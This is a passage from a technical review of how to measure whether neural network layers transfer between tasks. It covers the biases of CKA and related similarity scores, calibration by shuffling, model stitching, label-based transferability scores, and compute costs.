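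Two of the tests resemble Ding and colleagues' procedure. They correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions, among networks that differ only in their seed. Three others use groups of networks trained in different ways, and a good measure should give higher similarity within a group than between groups. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how much the training data was augmented, or how reliably an artificial "shortcut" in the input predicts the label. The last test checks whether a measure scores neighbouring layers of a network as more similar than distant ones.

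No measure did best throughout. The table shows where some of them came among the 24, ordered by their median rank over all tests and architectures in each domain:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 13 | 10 |
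| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |

Jaccard similarity lists each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations and divides the number in both lists by the number in either. Distance correlation compares the two tables of distances between inputs, much as CKA compares tables of dot products. Few people use distance correlation for neural networks, but it was the only measure to rank in the top three in all three domains. Most measures' ranks also varied widely within a domain, so a measure with a good median rank may still rank poorly on a particular architecture.

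The shortcut test is the most relevant to generality because it checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that solve the same task with different features. For a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, CKA, Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity all separated the groups perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64, and CKA reached 0.38. PWCCA varied even more between architectures in the layer test, where its correlation with the distance between layers was 1.00 in BERT and in the graph network GraphSAGE, but 0.11 in ResNet-18.

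The measures were poor at tracking differences in accuracy between seeds. In the same three examples, the best correlation among the 24 was 0.42 for GraphSAGE, 0.35 for BERT and 0.36 for ResNet-18, each time with a different measure. A measure that worked on one architecture often did badly on another.

*ReSi* uses only the last hidden layer in all its tests except the layer test. That layer is usually the most specific part of a network, so the rankings may not hold for the early and middle layers, where choosing a cut is hardest. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by the test that best matches its intended use, but none of the six tests involves transfer, so the benchmark doesn't yet have a matching test for feature generality.

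### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Two unrelated layers can have a CKA close to 1 if they have many neurons and the sample of inputs is small. CKA compares two tables, one per layer, of dot products between the activations for different inputs. The diagonal of each table holds every input's dot product with itself, which is always positive and grows with the number of neurons. In a wide layer of unrelated neurons, the other entries are small by comparison. Both tables then have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, so their CKA is high.

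Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data that makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. For two unrelated layers with *p* neurons each and *n* inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ *p* / (*p* + *n* + 1).

| Neurons in each layer | CKA of unrelated layers, 1,000 inputs | With 10,000 inputs |
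|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 65,536 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The last row matches the size of a flattened convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid. The formula assumes independent neurons with equal variance, but neurons in real layers are strongly correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller.

This bias can produce the expected result, that early layers are general, even when it is false. Early convolutional layers have the largest grids and so, when flattened, the most neurons, which means their scores rise the most. Subtracting the seed baseline helps, since pairs trained on the same task have the same number of neurons. But if the bias has pushed both scores close to 1, the difference between them will be small even when the features differ a lot.

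CCA has a similar problem. If we shuffle one layer's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, mean squared CCA still averages p₂/(*n* − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider layer and *n* is the number of inputs. For two BERT layers with 768 neurons each and 5,000 inputs, that is 0.15.

The standard correction for CKA removes the diagonals and adjusts for the centring. The resulting *debiased CKA* can be slightly negative and averages about 0 for unrelated layers. Murphy and colleagues tested it by comparing layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at photographs. Shuffling the photographs should have destroyed any similarity, but ordinary CKA fell only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled and random data. With the photographs in the right order, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still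 zero for MEG, so ordinary CKA's apparent match with the MEG recordings came entirely from the bias.

Ordinary CKA can rise when a representation gets worse. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added random noise to language-model representations and, separately, shuffled the pairing of inputs. Both changes increased ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. With enough inputs, the correction works very well. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used 25,000 inputs for layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, and debiased CKA for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054. By the formula above, ordinary CKA could have been 0.04 to 0.08. The correction matters most when computing CKA in small batches to save memory, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) does, because the bias within each batch would otherwise be severe.

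Debiasing formulas exist only for particular scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a method that works for any of them. They shuffle the inputs of one network, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times to find out how high it gets by chance. If τ is the level that only 5% of the chance scores exceed, and the score's maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

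max[(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

For example, with τ = 0.4, an observed score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and any score below 0.4 becomes 0. For CKA, the results closely match those of the debiasing formula.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks converge on the same representation as they become more capable, even if some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with and without the calibration. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap between nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85.

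Nearest-neighbour scores remained reliable because their chance level doesn't depend on width. If each of *n* inputs has *k* neighbours, two unrelated layers share a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of them on average, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. This may partly explain why such scores predicted compatibility better than CKA in *To Align or Not To Align*.

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so shuffling frames from the same video individually sets the chance level too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend keeping such groups together when shuffling. Their calibration tests only whether two layers have anything in common. Layers from networks trained on different tasks nearly always do, if only because they receive the same inputs, so a calibrated score needs a seed baseline as much as an uncalibrated one does.

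### A few points that dominate the score

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA can collapse when part of a representation moves. Take a centred representation X, leave a fraction ρ of its points where they are, and move all the others a distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows, the CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

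[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / *q*) · √D,

where m is the average of the points that stayed put, *q* is the average squared length of all the points, and D is the *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². This ratio estimates how many directions the layer really uses. It equals the number of neurons if all the variances λᵢ are the same and falls to 1 if a single direction has all the variance.

The most extreme case is a single outlier. With 10,000 points, a participation ratio of 100, and an outlier whose original length was average, CKA approaches about 10/10,000, or 0.001, as the outlier moves farther out. It falls this low even though the two representations agree on the other 9,999 inputs. The cause is again squaring, which eventually makes the outlier's dot product with itself much larger than the rest of the table.

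Moving a whole class can also change the score without affecting a classifier. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and found linear boundaries that classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then moved one class further from the others, in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the two versions fell to nearly 0, although the same classifier was right for more than 90% of the images in both. A frozen transfer test with those ten classes would have shown almost no difference.

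They also manipulated the scores of a working network by retraining it to keep its outputs while matching a chosen pattern of CKA values between its layers. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity of all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin with little loss of accuracy. A plot of the last hidden layer of a network with raised scores showed that retraining had raised them by moving a group of points from one class far away from the rest, as in the theorem.

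These changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that they may never occur in many applications. But outliers do arise in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues cite work showing that a few dominant images cause the blocks of very similar layers seen in CKA comparisons of large networks.

Rank-based scores limit the effect of outliers. In RSA with 500 images, one outlier affects only 499 of the 124,750 pairs, however far away it is. Nearest-neighbour scores are similarly robust. CKA with a kernel that responds only to very close points was unaffected when Davari and colleagues moved a whole cluster of artificial data, but that version is also less informative in general. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes another variant, which first approximates the lower-dimensional surface that the data lie close to. A simpler option is to recompute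 CKA without the few inputs that have the longest activation vectors. If the score changes a lot, it mostly reflected those inputs.

None of these remedies shows whether an outlying group matters. If the group that moved contains the only images of a class in task B, its position may be the most useful thing about the layer. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, which will at least reveal conflicting results, but researchers still have to decide which measure to rely on.

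### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two photographs with nearly identical pixels usually produce similar activations in the first layer of any network, trained or not. CKA and RSA compare tables of similarities between inputs, so two networks can get a high score merely because both preserve similarities already present in the data.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two effectively random networks by adding a large amount of noise to the weights of a pretrained ResNet-18, with different noise for each. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 images, whereas the first layers of the original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95.

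Their correction treats the inputs as a third representation. Let K be the table of similarities between inputs in a layer, and K₀ the same table computed from the raw pixels. They subtract as much of K₀ as a linear regression can explain:

K′ = K − αK₀, with α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ⟨K₀, K₀⟩,

where ⟨K, K₀⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. After removing any negative eigenvalues from K′, which CKA can't handle, they compute CKA from the corrected tables of the two networks. In the example, the score fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned pair, which puts them in the expected order. (The example used only 20 images, so some of the original 0.99 was probably small-sample bias. Subtracting K₀ removes part of that too, because K₀ has a bright diagonal of its own.)

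Cui and colleagues then tested whether the scores could distinguish real similarity from chance. They compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how often the similarity exceeded the range found among random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA exceeded that range for none of the 50 networks with one kind of random network and for 28% with another. The corrected score exceeded it for all 50 with both kinds. From the fifth block on, the corrected score also rarely exceeded the range. The deeper layers may really be different, or they may transform the inputs in ways that a linear regression can't remove.

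The correction also affected comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and estimated how similar each language's data were to English by how poorly a classifier could tell the two apart. The model's representations before and after fine-tuning should be more similar for languages closer to English. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closeness to English, the opposite of the expected direction, while the corrected score had a correlation of 0.92. In a similar test on four styles of image, the correction raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.90. These correlations are uncertain because each rests on only four languages or styles, and they test the scores against the similarity of the data, not the success of transfer. When Cui and colleagues used the scores to predict accuracy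 on corrupted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

The corrected score is better for finding out whether two networks have learned the same changes to the input, and so whether training on A contributed anything that B could use. But because it removes inherited similarity, it could make a layer that copies its input look specific, although that layer is general by the 2014 definition. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected scores shows how much of a layer's apparent generality was already present in the pixels.

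### The choice of dataset

A similarity score describes two networks on one set of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much the choice of inputs affects the score. They computed CKA for all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, from everyday photographs to satellite and medical images. They then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets.

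The mean correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset tended to be relatively similar on another, but with many exceptions. Similarities measured on aircraft photographs and medical images agreed poorly with those measured on almost all other datasets. Very high and very low similarities were fairly stable, but those in the middle of the range, on which close decisions depend, varied most.

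How the models were trained affected the consistency of their similarities more than their architecture or size did. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities, while similarities between models trained on class labels and models trained on images with captions were the least consistent. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on labels or captions ties the features to the categories or descriptions in the training data, so the features behave less predictably on images outside them.

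Whether similarity is related to performance also depends on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with dissimilar representations usually had very different accuracies. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. Photographs with varied subjects and backgrounds can probably be classified well in more than one way, so a low similarity score on them is weaker evidence that one model's features wouldn't suit another's task.

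No formula corrects for this. The best remedy is to use inputs from the target task, as the results for Pascal VOC also suggested, and to repeat the calculation on a second dataset to see whether the conclusion holds. For data on the scale of ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found that a varied sample of 10,000 images gave accurate CKA values. If the target task has only a few hundred images, though, one has to either accept the bias and noise of a small sample or use a larger sample of images from outside the task.

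### Networks of different design

The simplest comparison is between networks of the same architecture, each trained on a different task. But the available models for A and B may have different architectures, and the score then mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the architecture. *Measuring the Measures* ranks similarity measures by how well they separate families of architecture, such as convolutional networks and transformers. A high rank in such a test could be a disadvantage for measuring generality, because the measure is sensitive to architecture.

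CKA and CCA can compare layers of different widths, but width still affects the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that as networks got wider, CKA between them approached 1, first in the early layers. Some of this is real convergence, but small samples also bias CKA upward.

Recording only some of a layer's neurons has the opposite effect. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of about

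1 / √[(1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂)],

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the full layers. If both full layers have a ratio of 300 and someone records 200 neurons from each, two perfectly matching layers will have a CKA of about 0.40. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that corrects for both the inputs and the neurons, with a small bias left over because it is still a ratio of estimates.

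Neuroscientists need this correction because they can record only a fraction of the brain's neurons. For artificial networks, it matters mainly when researchers sample neurons from a very large layer to save memory. When they record every neuron in a narrow layer, there is no sampling to correct for. If that layer can hold less information than a wide one, the difference is real and may affect transfer.

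*ContraSim* (Rahamim and Belinkov, 2023) compares layers of different widths by training a small network for each layer to map its representations into a common space. The training uses examples of representations that should match and representations that shouldn't. For two networks trained on different tasks, however, whether their layers match is what the comparison is meant to find out.

Treating each position in a convolutional layer's grid as a separate row requires both layers to have grids of the same size, but one may be 14 by 14 and the other 7 by 7. Averaging each channel over all positions makes the layers comparable but discards information about where things are in the image, which matters for a target task such as segmentation. Shrinking the larger grid to match the smaller keeps some of this information. Flattening the grids, so that each channel at each position counts as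 a separate neuron, needs no matching but brings back the problem of too many neurons.

Treating positions as rows also makes the sample look larger than it is. A thousand images with 196 positions each give 196,000 rows, but neighbouring positions show nearly the same thing. The shuffling method should therefore shuffle whole images, keeping each image's positions together. Even then, different kinds of layer may not be comparable. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between convolutional layers and the deconvolutional layers that turn a representation back into an image, so in such cases it interprets only changes in the scores, not their absolute values.

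**Tokens in transformers.** A transformer has one activation vector for every token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), so researchers must choose what counts as the representation of an input. *ReSi* uses the vector that the classifier receives, which belongs to a special classification token in BERT and to the last token in the language model SmolLM2. It also repeats its tests with the average over all tokens. Gröger and colleagues use the classification token for vision models and the average for language models.

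Summarising a transformer layer by its classification token or by the average of its tokens discards information. In early layers, the classification token may contain little information about the rest of the input, and averaging removes the record of which token carried what. In a frozen transfer test, the new upper layers receive all the tokens, so they can use information that either summary omits. Computing the score both ways is a useful check, but the two scores can agree even when both summaries omit something.

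Layer 6 of a 12-layer transformer has no obvious counterpart in a 50-layer convolutional network, so researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best score will be by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs, the expected maximum can exceed the average chance score by an amount that grows with √(log M), so deeper networks can look more similar just because they have more layers.

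Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't fix this. To get the chance distribution of the maximum score, one has to shuffle the inputs, apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, find the best match again, and repeat with new shuffles. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for every score it reports.

The best match may be wrong even when its score is above chance. Rahamim and Belinkov tested this on networks that differed only in their random seed, where the correct match is known. CKA identified the corresponding layer 72% and 77% of the time for BERT models on two text datasets, and 78% and 75% of the time for vision transformers on two image datasets. PWCCA did so between 38% and 55% of the time. Since CKA was wrong about a quarter of the time for networks of identical design, it will probably be less reliable for networks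 of different designs.

If the network trained on A is a transformer and the one trained on B is convolutional, the seed baseline should also come from a transformer and a convolutional network, both trained on the same task and compared with the same search for the best match. Pairs of transformers trained on A are not a fair baseline because they share a design as well as a task. The mixed pair removes the average effect of the difference in design, but not effects specific to a particular combination of design and task. The frozen transfer test avoids the problem because it doesn't require a matching layer in another network.

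## What each method costs and what evidence it buys

The frozen transfer test avoids most of these distortions because it measures accuracy on the target task directly, but it needs a new training run for every cut.

Yosinski and colleagues took 9.5 days on a GPU to train each network. Testing one split of ImageNet in both directions requires 56 networks (seven cuts, four kinds of network and two target groups), in addition to the two base networks. Training those 56 takes 532 GPU-days, or 266 without the fine-tuned networks. Current hardware is much faster, but it speeds up both methods, so the number of runs is a better basis for comparing them than the hours.

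Magill and colleagues report how long both methods took on the same networks. Both methods needed the 224 networks trained for the Poisson problem, which took about two hours each, or 448 hours in total. Computing all the SVCCA results then took about 15 minutes, while the transfer check took hundreds of extra hours. The check required 256 runs (four layers, four seeds, four widths and four kinds of network), which would take about 512 hours if each run took as long as training one of the original networks. The check therefore probably took longer than training all 224 networks, although it covered only 4 of the 336 combinations of width and ordered pair of tasks, or about 1%.

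### Counting the runs

With T tasks, L cuts and s seeds, a similarity study trains Ts networks. The frozen transfer test needs the same networks to copy layers from. It then adds one run for every ordered pair of different tasks, at every cut and seed, and the selffer control adds one for every task, cut and seed:

T(T − 1)Ls + TLs = T²Ls.

For one width of the Poisson networks, T = 7, L = 4 and s = 4:

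| Step | Runs | Time at 2 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Base networks, needed for both methods | 28 | 56 hours |
| Similarity scores | 0 | minutes |
| Frozen transfer networks | 672 | 1,344 hours |
| Selffer controls | 112 | 224 hours |

Including the time to train the base networks, the similarity study takes about 56 hours and the full transfer study takes 1,624, about 29 times as long. Magill and colleagues describe their method as "several orders of magnitude faster", which is true only once the base networks have been trained. After that, the comparison takes minutes, while retraining for the transfer study takes 1,568 hours, more than 6,000 times as long.

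If every run takes equally long and the comparisons take almost no time, the overall saving is

(Ts + T²Ls) / Ts = 1 + TL.

With two tasks and seven cuts, as in the 2014 experiment, transfer tests require training 15 times as many networks as similarity scores do. This ratio grows with every task added and doesn't depend on the number of seeds.

These figures are somewhat too high for training with frozen layers. A frozen layer needs no weight updates, and if the training inputs never change, one can compute its activations once, store them, and train only the layers above. Storing activations wouldn't have worked for the Poisson networks, which received new random points throughout training.

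### Free source networks and missing target networks

Sometimes all the base networks are already available. Dwivedi and Roig downloaded the Taskonomy networks, so they only had to run images through them and compare the results. With more than 400 images, the scores always correlated above 0.99 with those from 2,000 images. The transfers they were trying to predict had taken years of GPU time.

Similarity scores save much less training when the target task is new. Suppose K pretrained sources are available, but nobody has trained a network on the target. A similarity study then has to train at least one target network. Ranking the sources by frozen transfer at a single cut, without controls, takes K training runs, so with 20 sources the saving is at most 20-fold. With one source and one cut, there is no saving because both methods require one training run on the target task, and the frozen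 run measures transfer directly.

The seed baseline can make measuring similarity take more computation than testing transfer, because it requires a second target network and a second source network. If the source is a large public model, retraining it from another seed could take more computation than all the transfer runs together. Using a small or partly trained target network, as Dwivedi and Roig did, reduces the computation for the target but not for the source.

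Retraining takes less computation when the target dataset is small. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks from 12 sources on each of eight medical datasets and recorded the electricity used. The total was 0.42 kilowatt-hours for a set of 546 breast ultrasound images and 65.68 kilowatt-hours for 97,477 retinal scans, though the comparison is rough because they used different GPUs for the two. Transfer learning is most useful when labels are scarce, and there is also the least reason to avoid retraining a network of this size in that situation.

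### The cost of the scores themselves

For two layers with *p* neurons each and *n* inputs, the main costs are roughly as follows:

| Score | Multiplications | Largest table to store, besides the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, comparing neurons | 3*np*² | *p* × *p* |
| Linear CKA, comparing inputs | 2*n*²*p* | *n* × *n* |
| CCA | a small multiple of *np*² + *p*³ | *p* × *p* |
| Procrustes distance | *np*² plus a small multiple of *p*³ | *p* × *p* |
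| RSA | 2*n*²*p*, plus sorting *n*²/2 values per layer | *n* × *n* |

CKA can be computed by comparing neurons or by comparing inputs. Both give the same result, so one can use whichever is faster. With 10,000 inputs and 512 neurons, comparing neurons takes about 8 billion multiplications, about as many as ResNet-50 uses to process two images. For a flattened convolutional layer with 65,536 neurons, a table comparing every pair of neurons would have 4.3 billion entries and take up 17 gigabytes, while a table comparing 10,000 inputs takes up only 0.4 gigabytes. *SOTAlign* (2026), which uses CKA to align vision and language models, also finds that activations and these tables account for most of the memory.

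Recording the activations usually takes longer than comparing them, but it takes far less computation than training. A training step takes about three times as much computation as running the network on the same images, so training for ninety passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 35,000 times as much as recording activations for 10,000 images. Even 200 shuffles to find the chance level of a score add little by comparison.

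### Tests between the two extremes

Several other tests take less computation than retraining all the upper layers and provide more direct evidence of usefulness than a similarity score does. In the table, A is the source task and B the target:

| Test | Labels for B | Network trained on B | What has to be fitted | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | no | yes | nothing, or a linear map | the two layers have similar activations |
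| LEEP | yes | no | a table of class frequencies | A's predicted classes help predict B's labels |
| LogME | yes | no | a Bayesian linear model | a weighted sum of A's features can predict B's labels |
| Linear probe | yes | no | a linear classifier | a linear classifier can solve B from A's features |
| Model stitching | yes | yes | one connecting layer | B's existing upper layers can use A's features |
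| Frozen transfer | yes | only for the control | all the upper layers | new upper layers can solve B from A's features |

Linear probes often give the most evidence for the compute they use, because they need no network trained on B. Their main weakness is in the early layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that an early layer rarely separates the classes linearly, so its probe accuracy is low even when its features are excellent. Higher probe accuracy in later layers therefore doesn't mean that those layers are more general.

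If a network trained on B is available, a simple correction is to train one probe on layer *n* of the network trained on A and another on layer *n* of the network trained on B, both with B's labels, and subtract the first probe's accuracy from the second's. Like the selffer control, this removes a loss that would occur even if the features had been learned on B.

### Model stitching

Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower part of one network to the upper part of another and trained only the connecting layer. For convolutional networks, this layer was a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels in the same way at every position. The *stitching penalty* is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. A penalty of 3 percentage points means 3 more errors per 100 examples, whereas a CKA of 0.8 has no equally clear practical meaning.

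Stitching often gave quite different results from CKA. Networks that differed only in their seed and training sample could be stitched at any layer with almost no penalty. When one CIFAR-10 network was trained with labels and the other without, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Stitching can also show that one network's features are better. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas CKA could only have shown that the two differed.

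One experiment comes close to testing generality. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then stitched its lower layers into a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The first half of the animal-object network's layers worked as well as the layers they replaced.

A successful stitch is strong evidence that the frozen layers are useful for B. In a convolutional network, the next layer can absorb the connecting layer, so the frozen transfer test could in principle have produced the stitched network. Its accuracy is therefore a lower bound on what the best new upper layers could achieve. A failed stitch is much weaker evidence that the frozen layers are not useful, since new upper layers might succeed where B's old ones don't.

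Stitching takes more computation than CKA, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. Each training step must pass the error back through the upper layers, so stitching takes less computation than a frozen transfer run mostly because it needs fewer steps.

### Why a good stitch can mislead

Later studies found that stitching can succeed between layers that have very little in common. *Model Stitching*, a follow-up to Bansal and colleagues' work, had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy in small ResNets. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then tested whether stitching could pass two basic checks. Within a network, every layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks that differ only in their seed, it should be most similar to the layer in the same position. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on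 CIFAR-10, and recorded how often each method chose the right layer:

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Different seeds, ResNet | Different seeds, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Stitching, trained on the labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

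Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the connecting layer learning to produce activations unlike any the upper layers normally receive, but which still lead to the right answers. *Direct matching* avoids this by fitting the connecting layer to reproduce the other network's activations, without using the labels. It needs only a least-squares fit, whereas Balogh and Jelasity trained each ordinary stitch for 30 epochs. Direct matching can be too strict, however, because it also penalizes errors in directions that the upper layers ignore.

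Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give more extreme examples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to recognise plain patches of colour. On images where each digit had its own background colour, the colour network's lower layers worked well when stitched to the digit network's upper layers. Stitching still succeeded when Smith and colleagues replaced the lower layers with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one for each class.

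These results are a serious problem for using stitching to measure similarity, but much less of a problem for using it to measure generality. If the background colour predicts the digit, colour features are useful for classifying those images, and a frozen transfer test on the same images would also succeed. Testing on images where colour and digit are unrelated fixes this for both methods. The clustered noise succeeded because it already separated the classes, which a linear probe would also have shown. Running a probe alongside each stitch therefore makes sense, as does stitching an untrained network as a control.

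Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the lower network responds to it almost exactly as it does to the image. They then train the connecting layer on these artificial inputs. If the other network relies on details that the first one ignores, it will respond differently to the image and its substitute, and the stitched network will perform worse. This is a better test of whether two networks use the same information, but features can be general even if the networks don't.

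### Scores that use the target's labels

LEEP and LogME estimate how well a pretrained network will transfer from one pass over the labelled target data. LEEP starts with the probability θ(x)_z that the source network gives to each of its own classes z for a target image x. It uses these to estimate P(y | z), how often each target label y goes with each source class. The score is the average log-probability of the correct labels, which *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) writes as

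LEEP = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) θ(xᵢ)_z.

For example, suppose a source network has two classes, dog and truck, and half the target images show animals and half show vehicles. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for every animal and 0.1 for every vehicle. If the target labels are animal and vehicle, the correct label gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and LEEP is log 0.82, or −0.20. If the labels are day and night, and each is equally common among animals and vehicles, the correct label gets a probability of 0.5, the same as guessing, and LEEP is log 0.5, or −0.69.

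LEEP uses only the network's final output, so it can't compare layers. A variant called N-LEEP replaces the source classifier with a mixture of Gaussian clusters fitted to the features, which, as *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) explains, also makes it usable for networks trained without labels. LogME works with the features of any layer. It assumes that each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and calculates how probable the actual labels are, averaged over all possible weights:

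LogME = (1/*Cn*) Σ_c log p(y_c | F),

where F is the matrix of features, C is the number of classes and y_c records which inputs belong to class *c*. It resembles a linear probe with an automatically chosen penalty on the weights.

Tests of these scores have had mixed results. They usually report *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, often with extra weight on the best models. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a τ of about 0.83 for LogME on two collections of surgical videos. TransRate, another label-based score, had a τ of about −0.19, so it tended to rank better models lower.

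Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, question whether good results on the usual image benchmark mean much. The benchmark has 11 pretrained networks, several of which are the same design in different sizes. Ranking the networks in one fixed order for every dataset, based mostly on size, gave a weighted τ of 0.91 on average, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six scores tested. The 0.91 is inflated because Singh and colleagues had seen which networks usually won, but picking the biggest network clearly works well on this benchmark. Once they removed the four largest variants, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

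Differences in score were also hard to interpret. On a dataset of pet photographs, a LogME difference of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

Claßen and colleagues tested seven label-based scores on their medical datasets and found little agreement with fine-tuning results. The scores also depended heavily on which images were sampled. Across five different samples, each containing 5% of the breast ultrasound images, LogME put a network trained on blood cell images first four times and last once. LEEP put the same network last every time.

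The fine-tuning results were unstable too. For the full breast dataset, a network trained on colon tissue ranked second of 12 by accuracy but eleventh by AUC. The blood-cell network ranked third, sixth or tenth by AUC, depending on which target images it was fine-tuned on. When the target was blood cells, every source reached an AUC of at least 0.99, so tiny differences determined the ranking. Some of the disagreement between the similarity scores and the fine-tuning rankings may therefore come from noise in the fine-tuning results. One retraining run per source isn't enough to rank near-ties, and similarity scores shouldn't be expected to reproduce a ranking that would change with a new sample.

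### A staged procedure

A study can combine the methods by computing similarity scores for many combinations of layer, source task and target task, and using retraining to check the scores. Before looking at results, researchers should decide how large a performance drop below the selffer control counts as specificity, for example 2 percentage points.

They then compute at least two scores for every case, with a seed baseline, and provisionally classify each case as general or specific. A linear probe is also useful if target labels are available. Cases are doubtful if they are close to the threshold or if the scores disagree, and clear otherwise.

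The next step is to do frozen transfer runs and selffer controls on a random sample from each group. Doubtful cases should be sampled at a higher rate because errors are most likely there. Clear cases also need checking, because a missing direction or a shared bias can make all the scores wrong at once.

To measure how well similarity scores agree with transfer tests, researchers should count layers wrongly classified as general separately from layers wrongly classified as specific. Any rank correlation should compare cases at the same depth, so that depth alone can't produce the agreement.

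The following example is invented, but has the same size as the Poisson study. Seven tasks and four layers give 42 × 4 = 168 cases. Suppose that 120 are clear and 48 are doubtful, and that researchers check 12 at random from each group:

| Group (invented data) | Cases | Checked | Wrong | Best estimate of wrong cases in the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 120 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 30 |
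| Doubtful | 48 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 12 to 36 |

Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 24 wrong cases out of 168, or 14%, but the intervals range from 12 to 66 wrong cases. Pooling the checks gives 6/24, or 25%, which is too high because the sample contains so many doubtful cases. Even if the checks find no errors among the clear cases, a quarter of all clear cases could still be wrong.

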